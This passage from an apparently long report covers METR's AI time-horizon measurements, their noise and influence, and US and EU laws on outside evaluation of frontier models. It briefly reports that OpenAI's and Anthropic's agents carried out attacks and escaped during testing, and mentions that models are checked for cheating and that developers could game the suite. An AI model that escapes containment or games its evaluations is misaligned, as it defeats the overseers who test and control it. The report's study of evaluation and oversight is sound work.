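chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

Here d is the number of doublings by which the model's horizon exceeds the length of the task, and the slope s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. As an illustration, take a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 64-hour task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so d is −2:

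1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

The model has about a 23% chance of completing the task. Tasks would have to be little more than three hours long for it to succeed 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than the staff who maintained it.

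The figures also apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine benchmarks and found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. In some fields, models could do only tasks that take people seconds or minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example where the time a task takes people poorly predicts how hard it is for AI.

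### The trend and its revisions

The 2025 paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3 at 110 minutes. Over those six years, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old ones. METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to random noise. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

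The next two results were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic then withheld from general release, and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR added that result to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

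| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are the January estimates. In early March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

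### Why the measurement is getting harder

METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. If all 31 of the long tasks took exactly eight hours, then with the same slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Doubling the horizon would add only about four completed tasks, so a few badly designed tasks could hide the difference.

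METR also knows less about how long the hardest tasks take. In January, it had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. In March, METR (2026) found that single human attempts were noisy, with only 80% falling within about three times a task's true length. The choice of tasks matters even more. Using only METR's private tasks would have lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

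Outside analysts have mostly found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could therefore be improving unevenly even if the measured horizon grows at a steady rate.

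On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

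METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a person has to judge each answer, and those judgments are hard to turn into a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain hard.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart has already misled people about ordinary work. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. These horizons are not METR's own measurements, and some of the gap may also come from how the tasks were timed, if the companies timed employees who already knew the work. METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than such people. That difference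 would not explain the whole gap, and the remainder is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand to a model.

### Testing models without the developer

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so METR could test them on another company's computers without DeepSeek's involvement. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put that model's autonomous abilities level with those of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed its successor at roughly the level of the best models of September 2024. METR found that by mid-2025, DeepSeek's models had reached the level of the leading models of late 2024.

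The findings also matter to American developers. Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend partly on what its competitors have, and METR's tests gave a public estimate of how far behind one competitor, DeepSeek, was. There is no evidence that Anthropic used that estimate in a decision or that DeepSeek changed anything in response.

The chart extends this approach to companies with which METR has published no partnership report on a model, including Google and xAI. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the figure. It needs at least one to two weeks per model to set up the tools, make about 1,000 runs and check for cheating. It also skips some models. After its May update, it still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

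A drawback of this independence is that METR's results come after the model's release. METR also can't learn directly about internal deployment by testing public models.

### Citation, changed argument or changed decision

The chart has a large audience. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) said the whole technology world could seem to be waiting for the chart's next update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting it, and quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang calling it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

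Attention is only the first step toward influence. Someone may cite the chart in support of what they already believed, change their argument because of it, or make a different decision. These are the clearest traceable uses:

| Use | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many governments, uses the chart as a key reference | Citation |
| OpenAI reported METR's estimate for GPT-5 in the model's system card | Citation |
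| OpenAI compared its models' performance on employees' tasks with their performance on METR's | Citation |
| Ajeya Cotra revised her view of progress in 2026 | Changed argument |
| Ryan Greenblatt used the trend to reassess his forecasts in 2025 | Changed argument |
| A developer delayed a model or added a safeguard because of its time horizon | No documented case |

The first entry comes from foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Such a report can bring the chart to ministers' attention, but its reference to the chart is not evidence that any minister acted.

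It is easier to show that the measurements changed arguments, because forecasters recorded their expectations. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR's 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra works at METR, so her change of mind is weak evidence that the chart influences people elsewhere.

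METR's measurements can also make people less alarmed, as happened with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded from METR's data that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

Two days before METR's November update, OpenAI published a comparison reporting that its models did worse on real work than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI was using METR's suite as a baseline in an argument about its own research. If it collected the data because people were drawing strong conclusions from METR's time-horizon chart, METR changed what the company disclosed. But OpenAI had its own reasons to measure how useful its models were to its staff.

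METR got one direct answer from a developer about its time-horizon chart. Claude Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on some of the publicly available tasks, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not. METR thought the scores looked legitimate because the model was also strong at similar optimization tasks elsewhere.

There is less evidence that the measurements have influenced safety policies and law. Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't specify a number of hours. METR has helped inform the US Senate, but the documented examples concern its work on the Hugging Face attack. METR says it also advises the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so officials could hear about its measurements directly, but none of this shows that the chart changed a law.

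Pressure could also plausibly come from an investor who believes the trend and asks a developer about its safeguards, or from an employee who refuses to work on a model. But the closest known cases are Anthropic's warning in its stock offering documents and the employees' July letter about pacing AI. Both concerned automated research, and nobody has traced either to METR's chart.

### Does the chart speed up competition?

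A long time horizon is a warning about autonomous AI, but it also helps sell the model to companies that want AI for software work. Developers near the top of the chart can expect free publicity, which gives those near the bottom a reason to catch up. The chart could therefore encourage developers to lengthen their models' time horizons, the opposite of what METR would want.

The Claude Opus 4.6 result shows how this can happen without any effort by the developer. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that the model's score did much to make progress look like it was accelerating. METR staff tried to restrain the reaction. David Rein, for example, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But screenshots of a rising line spread more easily than an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours. Before that result, *METR Time Horizons* had interpreted the January revision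 as roughly tenfold growth a year and used it to argue for short timelines to human-level AI.

Developers might also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, that many of these were cybersecurity contests, and that the task descriptions were public. A company could raise its score by training on similar contests, in which case METR's measure would be encouraging a skill that METR considers dangerous. METR has since enlarged the suite and keeps about 85% of the tasks private. There is no evidence that a developer has trained its models specifically to raise this score.

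METR justifies publishing its measurements by its mission, which is to inform the public about AI's capabilities and risks. Kwa and colleagues add that many developers have tied their safeguards to measures of what their models can do, so those commitments are only as good as the measurements. A public measure also helps outsiders notice when a company seems to understate its model's capabilities. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it also tests models to answer research questions or out of curiosity.

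The harm the chart does depends on what developers would know without it. They already test their own models, study their rivals' products and compete on many other benchmarks. Epoch's index of AI capabilities also showed progress speeding up in early 2024. A developer's managers probably learn little about the race from the chart, which limits how much it can accelerate them directly.

Outsiders learn much more from the measurements than developers do, and they can push developers either way. Investors may fund a faster race, while lawmakers may demand stronger safeguards. Investors can respond to a chart within days and lawmakers cannot, so the measurements pose a risk to safety even if most of METR's readers are worried. But nobody has traced a particular investment or safeguard to a time-horizon measurement. METR's move toward tasks that models do badly may reduce this risk a little,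 since a finding that Claude's evaluation designs are useless would do little to attract investors.

### Ranking safety instead of capability

Public pressure would be less ambiguous if developers competed over safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 editions. A developer can improve its grade by adopting a better policy or disclosing more, whereas it can raise its time horizon only by making a more capable model.

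The grades are also easier to dispute than METR's measurements. A company can run METR's public tasks and compare results, whereas a grade depends on which practices the experts count and how much weight they give each one. Google DeepMind responded to the index in July 2025 by saying it had not captured all of the company's safety work, and the response did not announce any new practice. Graders who rely on published documents may also reward a company for a good policy that it doesn't follow. An evaluator with access to staff and systems could catch this.

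Naam made a narrower comparison of the same kind when he criticized Anthropic. He praised OpenAI for publishing data on its internal tasks, thought Google was starting to follow, and called Anthropic irresponsible for redacting METR's best evidence about its research. He asked the companies to compete on transparency. Google's data appeared in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, so at least its disclosure has visibly changed, although Google may have planned this without regard to OpenAI or METR.

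METR has far better evidence for such comparisons but has mostly avoided making them. The Future of Life Institute can give a developer a bad grade without losing access it needs for its work, but it knows less about what happens inside the company.

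## Laws that require or encourage outside evaluation

METR avoids ranking developers partly because they can withdraw the access it depends on. Lawmakers could reduce that dependence by making outside evaluation compulsory. How much a law would change depends on whether it requires developers to have an outside evaluator, who chooses and pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may examine, who sees the findings, and whether a finding can stop a release. As of early December 2026, no law in force lets an outside evaluator stop a release.

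### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this currently means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The companies must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act itself does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

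The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It sets out what companies promise when they sign its safety chapter. The European Commission treats the code as one way to show compliance with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

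- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code came out. It must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

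The first exception should rarely cover a developer's most capable new model, which usually scores higher than its predecessors. The second is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed. It would at least have to justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. The evaluator is entitled to "adequate" access, which can include the model's internals, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, along with training data, computing power and engineering support. How much access the evaluator gets depends largely on what counts as adequate. The 20 business days given for testing are only an example, so a shorter test does not automatically violate the code.

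Evaluators have stronger rights once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access and may not retaliate over what they publish, if they follow certain rules, such as protecting users' data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. By contrast, the terms OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing.

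A signatory must normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It attaches any available outside evaluations, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to proceed. The AI Office may therefore have better evidence of evaluators' influence than anyone else outside the developers. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial details.

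The evaluator cannot block the release. A signatory promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but it makes that judgment itself, using criteria it wrote. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code requires outside testing before a model goes on the market, but not before staff start using it. Developers must run lighter tests throughout development, but they can do these themselves.

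### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they would not need the developer's invitation.

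The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may become the first test of these powers. On 14 October, Euronews reported the Commission's inquiry in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

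The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing, so it may not cover the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it does. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the EU's rules do not cover much of the danger METR studied in its four-company assessment, because that danger came from models developers were using internally.

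### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose outside evaluation but does not require them to arrange any. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It can comply by disclosing that it used none. If it does use an evaluator, it negotiates the terms itself and does not have to publish the evaluator's report.

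SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

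An early version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual third-party audit, but legislators dropped this requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor, Kathy Hochul, later removed that ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as sharing a core template with California's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both with laws that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

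In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, starting in 2028, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit them once a year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The law also doesn't require the audit to come before any particular release.

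### Two federal proposals

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two separate requirements for outside review. Large developers would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards and governance were adequate, including for internal use.

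The licensed organization could demand records, systems and interviews, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not read a bad report and quietly withdraw, as the silent exit option in METR's pilot allowed. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing its response to the recommended corrections. The organization would then give its opinion on whether those actions were enough, which Commerce would also receive. This process would document which findings led to changes, information the public record usually lacks today.

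If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days without first going to court, and could then issue renewable 90-day orders.

Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes three important differences:

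- Licensing: evaluators would certify themselves instead of obtaining a license, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that they would register with Commerce and that developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.
- Blocking a model: Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
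- State law: both proposals would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

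Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state law for three years. In the bill as introduced, the override has no end date. If the bill passed in that form, it would replace the Illinois audits, possibly before any had taken place.

Under either proposal, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No finding that METR or Apollo has published about a particular model clearly reaches that level. Apollo did not think an early version of Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe, and METR has repeatedly judged catastrophic risk to be low. So the emergency powers probably would not have changed the release of any model in those findings. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary process of recommendations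 and written responses might have had more effect.

| Law or bill | Must there be an outside evaluator? | Who chooses it? | Access | Who sees the findings? | Can a finding stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code, for signatories | Yes, with two exceptions | Developer | "Adequate", including internals where appropriate | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Developer decides; Commission can restrict the model |
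| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Public learns how far evaluators were involved | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yes, for an annual compliance audit | Developer | Guaranteed for the audit | Developer must publish audit results | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Developer; the largest must choose a licensed organization | Records, staff and systems | Commerce; public gets a redacted version | Commerce Secretary can suspend the model |

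### A serious finding a week before release

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to release a model, an outside evaluator finds that the model gives novices far more help with biological weapons than the developer's published limit allows.

When a developer gives an evaluator access voluntarily, the evaluator reports what it finds to its contact at the company. The developer can then delay the release, add a filter or release the model anyway. The contract determines whether the evaluator can tell anyone else, so the public may never learn of the findings.

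If an outside evaluator finds a serious risk in a model before release, California's SB 53 gives the evaluator no new way to stop the release. The developer would break the law by releasing the model if its own framework ruled that out, but it could weaken the framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The developer would also have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model, and leaving out the evaluator's finding could be misleading. The state's attorney general could sue for a penalty, most likely after people were already using the model.

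Under the EU code, the developer must consider the finding and can proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it proceeds, it should send the AI Office its reasoning, and normally the evaluator's report, by 8 June. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must supply without delay its reasons for proceeding. The Commission can then investigate and restrict the model, though officials may not learn of the problem until after the release.

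Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organization that considered the danger imminent and catastrophic would have to alert the Commerce Secretary to the finding by 4 June, leaving four days to issue an order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare a case and win it in court within those four days.

### Arguments for and against compulsory evaluation

Guaranteed access would help most where developers have kept evaluators out or limited what they could see. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, and Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. A legal right to access would also let evaluators criticize a company without fear of being denied data on their next assignment, although the company might still not give them that assignment.

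A common worry is that there are too few qualified evaluators. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each needed four studies of that size twice a year, the work would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or 24 people working 46 weeks a year. That is a manageable number of people, but few have the skills, and many of those work for developers or recently did. Strict independence rules would leave even fewer. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by delaying its requirement for licensed evaluators until a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take on work. It also requires an annual government report on the supply of evaluators and their independence.

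Evaluators' methods are also immature, as the inconclusive tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 showed. None of these laws or bills requires a positive verdict from evaluators. Such a requirement could hold back a safe model. But the laws and bills can still make inconclusive results more useful. The EU code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and the FRONTIER Act would make evaluators report what they could not assess. Rules written now could quickly become outdated. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, who argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

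When developers choose their own evaluators, lenient ones have an advantage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing partly addresses this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be strict. It would be more direct for the government to assign evaluators, but none of these laws routinely has it do so.

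The most convincing objection to the Illinois law is that its audits could become box-ticking. A compliance audit might catch tests that a developer ran late, as Anthropic did in its first year under its policy. It would be less likely to discover, as METR did in May 2026, that a company's main evidence was a badly designed survey. The FRONTIER Act requires both a compliance audit and a separate assessment of whether safeguards are adequate. That assessment depends much more on the evaluator's judgment, so developers would have more grounds to dispute it.

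Compulsory evaluation could also make developers less candid. Anthropic told METR about the missing survey answer when no regulator was involved. If such an admission could lead to a fine, lawyers might let staff answer only what the evaluator asked. The FRONTIER Act would penalize companies that refused access and exempt evaluators' reports from public records requests, but no law can make employees volunteer what an evaluator did not know to ask about. Developers have not always been candid under voluntary arrangements either, and staff who fear dismissal may say little under either system. The best protection is probably to keep voluntary research collaborations alongside compulsory assessments and have different organizations do each.

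On balance, the case for requiring outside evaluation is strong if evaluators judge whether safeguards are adequate and report to an official who can act before a release. The case for requiring an annual audit of whether a company followed its own rules is much weaker.

### Effects so far

No evaluator is publicly known to have gained access to a model or changed a release decision because of these laws. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 after the EU's enforcement powers took effect, but neither METR nor Anthropic attributed that access to the AI Act. SB 53 may have led developers to write more about outside evaluators in their system cards, though OpenAI was already writing about them in its system cards in 2023.

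Governments have influenced releases in other ways, such as the June 2026 export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but no independent evaluator is known to have prompted those actions. Two state attorneys general secured a power to halt releases at OpenAI, but that power belongs to a board committee, not an evaluator.
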